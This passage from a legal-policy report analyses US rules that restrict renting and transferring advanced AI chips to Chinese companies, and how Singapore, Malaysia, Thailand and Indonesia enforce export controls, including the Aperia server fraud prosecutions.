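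BIS anticipated part of this problem by counting linked data centres together. In Morrison Foerster's summary, data centres are linked if a network lets them pool their resources, share work and copy data so that they operate "as a unified whole". A digital connection can be enough, so an operator that runs two buildings in Johor and one in Batam as a single cloud region would have to combine their totals. An ordinary internet connection cannot be enough, because that would link every data centre in the world.

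The difficult case is a tenant that links the sites itself. A Chinese developer could rent clusters at ten unrelated sites and use its own software to spread one training job across them. The operators have not networked their buildings and may not know that the others are involved, but for the developer the ten clusters work as a single system. Training across distant sites is slower and harder because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, whereas serving a finished model to customers is easy to split between sites. The threshold therefore restricts a company that wants to run models less than one that wants to train a large model.

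Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments. A real separation may be legitimate compliance, but if an operator divides one cluster into two on paper and leaves the network unchanged, BIS could treat this as evasion, which the EAR separately prohibit.

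### Chips that change use or become part of something larger

An operator might buy 1,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks, lose those customers a year later, and rent the chips to a Chinese developer. The original seller did not know about a Chinese customer and did nothing wrong. Section 744.24 still applies, because changing from a permitted use to a controlled one is a new transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that it doesn't matter whether the person who now has the chips took part in the original sale. A company that buys a data centre second-hand therefore has the same duty.

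The *de minimis* rule normally exempts foreign products from the EAR if their controlled American components stay within a limit, usually 25 percent. In section 744.24, BIS has also removed this exemption for companies that reexport or transfer chips when there is knowledge of the prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

A prefabricated data centre module built in Japan, with its own cooling and power equipment, might fall outside the EAR under the ordinary calculation if US-origin AI chips made up 20 percent of its value. But if the module is going to a site that will serve a large Chinese tenant, BIS considers the chips inside rather than the module as a whole. This change matters less for an ordinary AI server, because the chips usually account for most of the price and would exceed 25 percent anyway.

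### Recommender systems and language models

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products, videos or posts to show each user. BIS considers that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the military and intelligence uses of advanced models, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage. The exemption benefits Chinese retailers and video platforms that serve customers in Southeast Asia. Some of these companies also develop language models.

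A platform of that kind might rent 2,500 H100s in Johor and use 2,000 to recommend videos and 500 to train a language model. If only the 500 training chips count, the total is 7,916,000 TPP and the operator needs no licence. If training the language model removes the exemption for the whole cluster, all 2,500 chips count and the total is 39,580,000 TPP, more than three times the limit. BIS's reason for the exemption is based on what the chips are used for rather than which company uses them, which favours counting only the 500.

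That answer assumes that the two groups stay separate. The same H100 can run video recommendations in the evening and train a language model overnight. A tenant free to reassign all 2,500 chips has access to far more computing power for non-exempt purposes than the threshold, and an operator that knows about the overnight training would have trouble relying on the exemption.

The two kinds of software also overlap, because recommender systems increasingly use language models to interpret product descriptions and comments. A small model trained only for that job is arguably part of the recommender system, but a general-purpose model that also runs a public chatbot probably is not, even if the company trained it with recommendations in mind. BIS could settle such cases with guidance, but the operator would still need to know what its tenant was running.

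### The deadline for existing services

A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November 2026 must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after that date, to continue. BIS gives the 90 days to existing computing services, and the data centres can be in countries with no US arms embargo, such as Malaysia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly described the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales and placed the affected data centres in countries under US arms embargoes.

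Operators must have the licence by the deadline, and a pending application is not enough. The EAR generally give the government 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting in mid-February. The public comment period ends on 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days before the deadline to clarify the threshold or the definition of linked data centres.

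BIS warns that operators without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but its introduction does not say that continuing the service will be a violation. How section 744.24 works may explain why. If a Chinese tenant has used the same servers for the same purpose since 2025, nobody has exported a chip or changed its use since the rule took effect, so there may be no transfer for BIS to license. BIS can still refuse later shipments of the replacement chips and new generations of hardware that an operator needs, because any supplier that knows about the Chinese tenant would need a licence to provide them.

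A legal commentary published by Mondaq called the allowance for "bona fide" operators in BIS's May 2026 guidance a "limited temporary reprieve". Operators with large Chinese tenants cannot safely assume that it will last beyond the February deadline.

### Objections to the rule

Applying for a licence could expose an operator to enforcement if BIS believes its earlier service was already unlawful. An application due by February may require the operator to describe years of business with a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster's warning that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about past data centre deployments therefore matters to operators now.

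Any dispute is likely to be over the wording of the 2023 requirement. The trade law note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes the requirement as applying to chips "destined for" companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The government could argue that a server installed in Johor to serve one Chinese developer was destined for that developer from the start. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension" of the existing requirement, which fits an argument that the old and new rules have the same purpose.

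Operators can reply more convincingly that the 2023 requirement did not cover tenants. The 2009 and 2014 opinions gave them good reason to think that a remote customer receives no controlled item, and a chip that a Malaysian company buys, keeps and runs is most naturally described as destined for that company. BIS also calls section 744.24 a "new control", which would have been largely unnecessary if the 2023 requirement had already covered tenants. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, read the law the same way when they introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. They said that customers could still rent chips that the controls stopped them from buying, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

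The reply is weaker if the Chinese tenant chose the servers, paid for them through an intermediary and had exclusive use of them from the day they arrived. The local company may then own them in name only.

A broader objection is that BIS is using its authority over goods to regulate a service that it had twice placed outside the EAR. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the EAR, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because end-use controls have always depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. If BIS can stop a chip from going to a weapons laboratory, it can also stop one from going to a data centre that would do the laboratory's calculations.

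The answer also works when an operator replaces Malaysian tenants with Chinese ones. No chip moves, but the Act itself defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS's case is weakest for tenants who were there before the rule and have changed nothing, because the February deadline applies to a service that involves no obvious export or transfer.

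BIS put the rule into effect without first inviting comments, and CyberScoop reports that it cited the 2018 Act as its authority. A challenge on that ground would be unlikely to succeed, because the Act exempts export control rules from the usual notice-and-comment procedure. It also exempts them from ordinary judicial review, under which a company could ask a court to strike down a rule as arbitrary. A challenger would instead have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

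In an unusual disclosure, BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department is responsible for the export control regulations. This makes it harder to tell which officials will interpret the rule's unclear terms. Outside drafting alone is unlikely to invalidate the rule, because BIS issued it in its own name.

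### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the doubt by giving BIS direct authority over the rental of computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for a Chinese customer to access a controlled chip remotely, whether or not anyone had shipped the chip or changed its use. That authority could cover existing tenants in Johor and, unlike section 744.24, customers of data centres in Virginia.

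The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024 that lapsed in the Senate. Opponents of the November 2026 rule can cite the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. This is only modest evidence, because Congress often passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim, and because section 744.24 uses the narrower power over hardware.

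The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but the Senate was considering other chip controls as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills that would tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Senator Jim Banks said measures by Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts were "baked into that bill", along with his own AI OVERWATCH Act, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

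Neither report mentions the Remote Access Security Act, so support for the package is not evidence that the Senate will adopt the act. Banks's bill would require a licence to ship advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. His office said in July that the version in the defence bill would codify for 18 months the administration's ban on shipping the most advanced chips. That provision would not affect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

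The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, and its sponsors say it would give American companies legal clarity when they do so. These reports could give BIS information about Chinese customers in the United States, but the bill would not require those customers or their cloud providers to obtain a licence, so it would not fill the gap either.

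## How Singapore and Malaysia police the chips that reach them

A reseller that ships H100 servers from Singapore to Shenzhen without a US licence breaks American law but may not break Singaporean law. Singapore's police can charge the reseller's directors only if it has broken Singaporean law. Malaysian police face the same limit when servers leave Johor.

Neither country has made the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) part of its own law. Each has a strategic trade law that covers the export, transit and brokering of goods with military uses. Both parliaments wrote these laws largely to keep equipment away from makers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so local authorities enforce the US chip controls only indirectly. Since July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) has required a permit for American AI chips leaving the country. Singapore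 has used fraud law against people who allegedly lied to server makers about who would use the machines.

| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Main statute | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 | Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
| Agency that issues permits | Singapore Customs | MITI, with specialist agencies for some goods |
| Acts covered | Export, transhipment, some transit, brokering of some items, electronic transfer of technology | Export, transhipment, transit, brokering, electronic transfer of technology |
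| Unlisted goods | Covered if linked to weapons of mass destruction or their missiles | Covered on similar grounds, with a special rule for US AI chips |
| Penalties | First conviction: up to two years in prison, and a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater | Prison and fines, which run to millions of ringgit for the gravest offences |

Goods in transit stay on the same ship, aircraft or truck as they cross a country. In transhipment, a carrier moves goods from one vessel to another on the way to a third country.

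### What Singapore's trade laws cover

Singapore bases its list of strategic goods on multilateral export control lists, including that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States adopted its entries for advanced AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, on its own, so they are not on the Wassenaar list.

The multilateral lists cover powerful computers but measure their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations need that precision, while AI models mostly run on 16 bits or fewer. A server full of H100s, which are fast at both, could need a Singapore permit because of its 64-bit speed. Some newer AI chips have far less 64-bit performance, so a server with a much higher total processing performance (TPP), the US measure, could fall outside the list. An exporter in Singapore has to classify the machine under both Singapore's rules and the US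 rules.

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act also has a catch-all clause, which controls unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects they will be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. An exporter would need a permit to ship servers it knew were going to a Chinese warhead laboratory, but probably not to ship them to a company training a chatbot, although BIS would require a licence for both shipments.

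The control on electronic transfers covers technology such as the design data for a listed item. A developer in Shenzhen that rents a server in Singapore receives the output of its own programs, so this control does not appear to apply to ordinary server rental.

Customs law also requires traders to declare accurately what they are shipping and where it is going. A false declaration is an offence under the Customs Act or the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. A trader who describes AI servers as ordinary office computers, or who names Johor as the final destination knowing the goods are bound for Shenzhen, risks prosecution even if the servers need no strategic goods permit. These laws are of little use against an exporter who declares everything accurately.

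Singapore's ministers have said that the country is not legally obliged to enforce another state's unilateral export controls. But in February 2025, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, promised to investigate any company using "deceptive or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that applied to it (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). As Tan described it, Singapore would be acting against the deception under its own laws.

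### The fraud case against three men

Later that month, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. According to AsiaOne, the investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown destination. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any foreign government.

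Police allege that Wei, Woon and the group's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, conspired to deceive the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that they are accused of falsely telling the suppliers, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. BIS's ultimate-parent test took effect in November 2023, which gave suppliers a strong reason to ask who the end user was.

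The charges against Li concern two communications with Super Micro in November 2023. He allegedly said he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Prosecutors allege that this account was false, though leasing out servers could have been lawful at the time.

Prosecutors have to prove that the defendants made the statements, that the statements were false or misleading, and that the defendants knew this and acted dishonestly or fraudulently. For the conspiracy charges, they also have to prove an agreement. They do not have to prove that any chips reached China, that BIS would have refused a licence, or that the servers were on Singapore's strategic goods list. The charges as reported also do not allege that the suppliers went unpaid. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to two years for a first conviction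 under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

Fraud charges also make it easier to work with other countries. Governments usually help each other's investigators only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. Lying to a supplier to obtain goods is a crime almost everywhere, whereas breaching the EAR is often a crime only in the United States.

The prosecution could still have difficulty with the term "end user". A cloud operator that installs servers, runs them and rents out their computing power can reasonably call itself the end user, even if all its customers are elsewhere. If an Aperia company did that, its statement to Dell may have been true, but the statement is much harder to defend if the company sold the servers on. Records of where the servers went could therefore matter a great deal, even though the charge is about what the company told Dell. Chua reports preliminary findings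 that the servers went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia.

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers want the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, and say that the deals had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). American rules did change repeatedly in those years, which could help to show that the defendants misunderstood what suppliers were asking, or why, but a false answer would still be false.

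The case has grown beyond the first three defendants. Singapore charged Lim in April 2026. In July it charged the Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, and added money laundering charges against Wei, Woon and Lim. Wei now faces 11 charges. He allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house, which the police have barred him from selling. According to Alkhatib, the date of pre-trial conferences for Wei and his three companies is 14 August. On 13 November, police charged a fifth person, a director linked to two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from the Aperia Group. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026), his 41 charges are for consenting to money laundering by those companies.

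That brings the total to five people and six companies. All the cases appear to be pending, so no court is known to have ruled on whether a false end-user statement about AI servers is fraud in Singapore. If a court acquitted a defendant because "end user" was ambiguous, that would weaken fraud charges, the main tool Singapore has used so far.

### Why a bill sent to Singapore does not put a chip there

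Suspicion of Singapore grew partly out of Nvidia's accounts. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue, about $23.7 billion, to Singapore, based on where it sent its bills. Nvidia also said that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, and that shipments to the country came to less than 2 percent (about $2.6 billion) of revenue. By those figures, Nvidia billed at least $21 billion to Singapore for products delivered elsewhere.

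Ordinary business arrangements can increase the Singapore figure in Nvidia's accounts without bringing any servers into the country. For example, a multinational's regional office in Singapore can order and pay for servers that a factory in Taiwan ships directly to a data centre in Tokyo. Tan told Parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore represented less than 1 percent of the company's overall revenue, and that the main users were large enterprises and the government.

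More Nvidia chips may pass through Singapore than the low shipment figures show, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers. If Nvidia delivers a chip to a server factory in Taiwan and the server maker then sends the finished machine to a reseller in Singapore, Nvidia's records may show only the delivery to Taiwan. The Aperia servers, for example, came from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Investigators would need the server makers' records and Singapore's customs data to count such machines.

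Billing a Singapore company matters for jurisdiction because the police there can investigate its directors, bank accounts and correspondence, even if the servers go straight from Taiwan to Johor. A false end-user statement sent from a Singapore office may leave more evidence there than the hardware does.

### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* was designed to control the movement and brokering of arms and other strategic items, as well as activities that "will or may facilitate" the making of weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023), describes the system as non-automatic licensing, which means MITI can refuse a permit rather than only record the shipment.

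MITI runs the system but relies on other agencies for most of the physical enforcement. MITI's *STA Consultation Day Slides 2016* (2016) list the police, customs, the maritime enforcement agency and the communications regulator as enforcement agencies. In practice, a customs officer at the port has to recognise a controlled server, and MITI has to confirm whether the exporter had a permit.

Parliament softened the Act in 2017 by turning its minimum fines into maximums (Conventus Law, 2017). The amendment also allowed the government to make offences compoundable, meaning an offender can pay a set sum instead of going to court. MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) presents the regulations that put this into effect. A quick settlement suits an exporter who makes a careless paperwork error, but a modest payment may not deter a smuggler who can sell a server in China at a large mark-up.

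Another 2017 change ended the requirement that exporters attach an end-use statement to every permit application. According to Conventus Law, they now need one only if MITI asks for it. Singapore's prosecutors have based their whole case on such statements. If a Malaysian exporter has never had to say who will use the servers, investigators have no false statement to charge. MITI could fix this for AI chips without new legislation by requiring a statement with every application.

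### The permit for American AI chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips "of US origin" would need a Strategic Trade Permit, with immediate effect. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, identifies the legal instrument as Directive No. 1/2025 of the Strategic Trade Controller and records that it also covers related technologies. The database lists no revocation date for the directive.

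MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the permit on section 12 of the Act, the catch-all clause. This is unusual because MITI did not first add the chips to its Strategic Items List, the ordinary way to control a product. Section 12 requires anyone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it, transhipping it or bringing it in transit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) describes the test as whether the item will be misused or used for "restricted activities".

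The permit requirement in MITI's announcement covers every shipment, whereas the catch-all clause in section 12 depends on what the exporter knows. If a Johor operator who suspects nothing sends ten faulty H100 servers back to the manufacturer in Taiwan for repair, section 12 alone would not require notice, but the operator would still need a permit.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act ties restricted activities to weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and training a language model in Shenzhen does not obviously qualify. A trader prosecuted for exporting without a permit could therefore argue that a directive under section 12 cannot impose a duty unless that section's conditions are met. MITI could reply that the chips' military potential always gives grounds for suspicion. The trader would lose this argument if the government added the chips to the Strategic Items List.

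MITI seems to have seen the permit as a temporary measure. According to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*, MITI said the requirement "serves to close regulatory gaps" while Malaysia reviewed whether to list the chips. The edition of the list in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* includes amendments only up to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive.

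Malaysia's use of "US origin" is also ambiguous, because under ordinary customs rules an H100 made in Taiwan may well count as Taiwanese, even though it is subject to the US Export Administration Regulations. Malaysia presumably means chips that American companies design or that US law controls, since a permit rule based on customs origin would not cover most of the hardware that prompted it. A clear technical definition, such as a threshold for total processing performance, would remove the ambiguity.

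MITI does not appear to have published how many permits it has granted or refused, and no prosecution for exporting AI chips without one is publicly known. This makes it hard to judge how the permit has worked. Exporters may have stopped shipping the chips, obtained permits, or shipped without permits and not been caught.

The permit requirement began in July 2025, five months after the last false statements alleged in the Aperia case. If servers left Malaysia before then, their exporters may have committed no offence under the Strategic Trade Act, provided that the servers were not on the Malaysian list and the exporters had no reason to suspect a weapons link. Malaysian investigators could therefore confirm that chips went to China and still find that the shipments complied with Malaysian law.

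### Chips that stay in Malaysia

Malaysia requires the permit when a chip leaves or passes through the country. A server shipped from Taiwan to a Johor data centre does not need one if it stays there, even if all its users are in China. Malaysian law does not restrict renting the server to those users, and the November 2026 rule did not change that.

Malaysia also has few records of the chips that stay. Teoh, in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026), reports that importers need no licence to bring in AI chips and that data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Importers still file customs declarations, but the tariff categories for computers generally do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers, according to Teoh, so it may know more about who uses a data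 centre in Johor than the ministry responsible for strategic trade does.

The export permit is harder to enforce without import records, because it produces a record only when an exporter is honest enough to apply. An inspector who finds 500 servers in a building cannot tell whether any are missing without knowing how many arrived. The most useful record would list each server's serial number at import, its owner, the building that houses it and every later move. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, could then ask an operator to account for specific machines.

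Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, sends officials to data centres and has called the visits part of "regular monitoring" of the sector. Officials can confirm that racks are full and running on the day they visit, but they learn little about tenants unless the operator has to open its customer records.

### What the two governments said about the November 2026 rule

Within a day of the announcement, Singapore's trade and digital ministries said that Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, and that it would act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) also reports that the ministries were talking to US authorities about how to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies.

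Under the ministries' wording, Singapore disapproves of companies that break American rules but punishes only those that break its own. The ministries did not promise to enforce the new licence requirement or the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Their request for trusted access concerns an immediate commercial problem, because Singapore companies lack the exemption from the destination licence that American companies have.

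Several Malaysian ministers responded over two weeks. On 18 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centre operators should comply with the American restrictions. He was also asking Washington to explain them, particularly the licensing requirements and the provision of data centre services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Johari said that Malaysia would notify all 117 approved data centre projects, some of them still under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

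A day later, his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, distinguished more clearly between the two legal systems. He said Malaysia would review under domestic law whether chips had left the country and whether the shipments were legal, while operators that wanted American chips also had to meet American rules (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). This leaves the operators responsible for satisfying BIS about their tenants.

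Malaysia has gone further in one respect, telling data centres not to deal with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six affiliates that the United States has blacklisted. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says in one place that Malaysia "asked" operators to comply and in another that it "ordered" them. The difference matters because the Strategic Trade Act controls exports and related dealings, and a lease between two companies in Johor is not an export. A request may still be effective, since operators that ignore it risk losing their own supply of American chips.

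On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the House of Representatives that Malaysia could agree to an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not extend this to companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

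Anwar was describing factories in Malaysia, but the November 2026 rule mainly covers finished chips that data centres import, so his answer does not settle whether Malaysia will help BIS find Chinese tenants above the computing power limit. He did say that such conditions were a matter for private companies, not the government, and that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. These remarks suggest that he will tolerate American rules that bind American companies but resist any demand that Malaysia itself exclude Chinese companies.

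### What the three governments share

Johari told Parliament the same day that Malaysia could not enforce US restrictions without better information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, and asked the United States for a list of the companies and data centre operators involved. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) reports that he wants to enter the names in a Malaysian registry and monitor whether the equipment later goes elsewhere.

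BIS may not have a complete list of the chips already in Malaysia. Many sales to Malaysian companies before 19 November would have produced no licence application, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Johor would not appear in US customs data. Nvidia and the server makers should have better records, at least of the first buyer. From now on, BIS will receive licence applications from Malaysian buyers and reports on shipments to American ones, so it should know much more about new imports than about the chips already installed.

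Singapore could supply part of the missing history, because its export declarations should name the exporter and declared recipient of any servers that crossed from Singapore to Johor, as the Aperia servers apparently did. MITI said on 13 November that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States. But Anwar said the same day that Malaysia had received no formal request from either country about Megaspeed's alleged diversion of chips, although it would "of course, collaborate".

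Malaysia has treated formal requests as a reason to act. Johari said on 10 November that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, citing a lack of "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". MITI later stressed that it had not cleared the company. Malaysian police may have been more active than the ministry. According to an earlier Malaysiakini report that Alhadjri and Zain link to, officers had been looking into an alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025.

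Singapore has complained about the United States rather than Malaysia. Its authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in a 2025 investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. AsiaOne reports that Singapore had sought information about Super Micro, the American server maker. A supplier's records could show what promises a customer made and which machines the customer received, the evidence a fraud prosecutor most needs.

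Washington may have held back because American agencies were pursuing their own inquiries, and prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence that could expose a source or reach a suspect. Even so, Singapore's complaint and Malaysia's request weaken the claim that lax local policing explains the whole enforcement gap. Malaysia chose not to license imports or require data centres to identify their users, and it could change both policies without American help. But neither government can compel an American supplier to hand over sales records as easily as Washington can.

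## What Thailand, Indonesia and their neighbours can enforce

Thailand put electronics and computers on its list of dual-use goods in 2026, but so far it requires export licences only for nuclear items. Indonesia has no general strategic trade law. Vietnam has set a threshold for AI chips, using the same measure of computing power as the United States, but the rule appears not to cover finished servers. In all three countries, a trader who honestly declared H100 servers and sent them to Shenzhen would probably break only American law.

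Most strategic trade laws in the region respond to UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Since 2004 it has obliged every UN member to control trade in materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other non-state groups. The US chip controls are instead meant to hold back a state's armed forces and the companies that might help them. A country can therefore meet its UN obligation and still let AI servers go to China.

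### Thailand lists computers but does not license them

Thailand's Trade Controls of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act took effect on 1 January 2020. It covers dual-use goods, technology and software as well as weapons, and applies to export, re-export, transit, transhipment and brokering. Most of its 32 articles have little effect until the Commerce Ministry issues detailed rules. The ministry's licensing arm, the Department of Foreign Trade, planned to control exports from 2020, transit from 2021, brokering from 2022 and technology transfers from 2023, according to its slides titled *Export Control System in Thailand*.

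Thailand's first licences for dual-use items became compulsory on 30 July 2026. KPMG's *Thailand introduces licensing for export and re-export of dual-use items (DUIs)* (2026) confirms that they cover only Category 0, which is nuclear materials, facilities and equipment. The full control list contains 83 dual-use items in ten categories, including electronics (Category 3) and computers (Category 4), according to Thairath's *Announcement of the List of Goods Related to the National Proliferation* (2026). Exporters can therefore still ship a listed Category 4 computer without a licence.

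KPMG reports that the ministry will extend licensing to navigation, marine and aerospace goods (Categories 7 to 9) "over the next few years", and to the remaining categories after that. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *Thailand's Export Control Regime* (2026) gives a faster timetable, in which more categories could be added by early 2027. Neither firm expects computers to be the next goods covered.

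Thailand could move faster. Its control committee approved the licensing plan on 10 November 2025, and exporters needed licences less than nine months later. The electronic system now exists, so adding a category should take less work than building it did.

Even then, licensing Category 4 might not cover the newest AI servers. Alvarez & Marsal describe the Thai list as largely based on the European Union's 2023 list, which, like Singapore's, rates computers by their 64-bit speed. The European threshold is 70 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations a second and the weighting is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 performs 34 trillion ordinary 64-bit operations a second:

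8 × 34 = 272 teraflops for a server of eight

272 × 0.3 = 82 weighted teraflops

272 × 0.9 = 245 weighted teraflops

The H100 server exceeds the threshold with either weighting. A server with eight of Nvidia's later B300 processors has only about 10 teraflops of 64-bit capacity, or at most 9 weighted teraflops, yet each B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100. If Thailand copied the European test unchanged, it would eventually require a licence to export the older server but not the more powerful one. The EU added advanced computing chips to its own list in 2025, but Thailand used an earlier edition.

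### What Thai officials can stop now

Thailand's catch-all clause works differently from those in Singapore and Malaysia. Rajah & Tann's *New Regulation on DUI Control Measure* (2021) explains that, under a 2021 notification, exporters have no general duty to screen every shipment. The Department of Foreign Trade investigates when it has information, whether its own or from a government agency, that a shipment may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The companies involved can then present their own checks on the buyer. If the department still finds a risk, it notifies the companies and customs, and the shipment is banned. The companies cannot apply for a licence, but they can appeal to the commerce minister within 30 days.

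This power also covers transit and transhipment. Officials can block a dangerous cargo passing through Bangkok, but the carrier will not normally have applied for a permit, because Thailand is still studying whether to control transit and transhipment routinely.

The clause helps BIS only if the case has a weapons link. The department considers whether the goods are on the control list and whether anyone involved is on a UN sanctions list or has been reported under Resolution 1540. A Chinese company that wants H100s to train a chatbot would normally be neither on a sanctions list nor reported under the resolution. Thailand's 2026 list also has a second schedule of 315 items that deserve extra scrutiny, but Alvarez & Marsal note that it currently creates no licensing or reporting duty.

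Thai customs enforces the nuclear licences through an electronic check, which FedEx's *New Export Control Requirements for Potential Dual-Use Items (DUI)* describes. The exporter of a product under a flagged tariff code enters the product's technical details into the department's system. A product below the technical limits gets an exemption code, and one above them needs a licence. Customs will not clear the shipment without one or the other. The check covers 342 tariff codes, according to UPS's *New Export Permit Linking Requirement for Dual-Use Items*, so it already affects many ordinary industrial goods.

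Thailand could use the same lock for AI servers, but it works only if the exporter declares the right code. A smuggler who describes servers as office equipment may never trigger it, but Thai customs law punishes that false declaration whether or not the goods need a strategic licence.

The penalties under the 2019 act are light for this trade. A basic violation carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 200,000 baht (roughly US$6,000), a small fraction of the price of one H100 server. The maximum rises to ten years and one million baht if the offender meant to harm others or to help make or acquire weapons of mass destruction. Thai nationals and residents can also be prosecuted for offences committed abroad. That could matter for a Bangkok broker who arranges shipments between other countries, once Thailand has rules covering such deals.

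No Thai investigation into AI chip exports is publicly known, despite a large suspected case. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect the Bangkok company OBON of helping to send servers to China. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON when the article appeared in May, and Alibaba denied any involvement. A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

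Missing data is a weaker excuse in Thailand than in Malaysia, where the trade minister complained that he did not know who was importing the chips. Bloomberg traced rises and falls in OBON's imports using commercially compiled records for the tariff code that covers AI servers, and Thai customs presumably has at least the same information. But Thailand had no rule requiring a licence for such servers to leave the country, so even a thorough investigation might have found only customs offences or fraud.

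### What Indonesia can do without a strategic trade law

Indonesia controls some sensitive goods through separate laws on nuclear energy, chemical weapons and the defence industry. None of these laws contains a general list of dual-use goods or a catch-all clause for unlisted ones. An Indonesian company that sends AI servers from Batam to Shenzhen therefore needs no strategic trade permit, and no Indonesian agency is responsible for checking who will use them.

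A 2026 Indonesian regulation requires exporters of "strategic" commodities to sell through a state-owned company. PwC's *Legal Alert No. 67/2026* (2026) shows that the regulation concerns natural resources. Its aims include stable domestic supply and keeping more of the value in Indonesia, and it has nothing to do with military uses.

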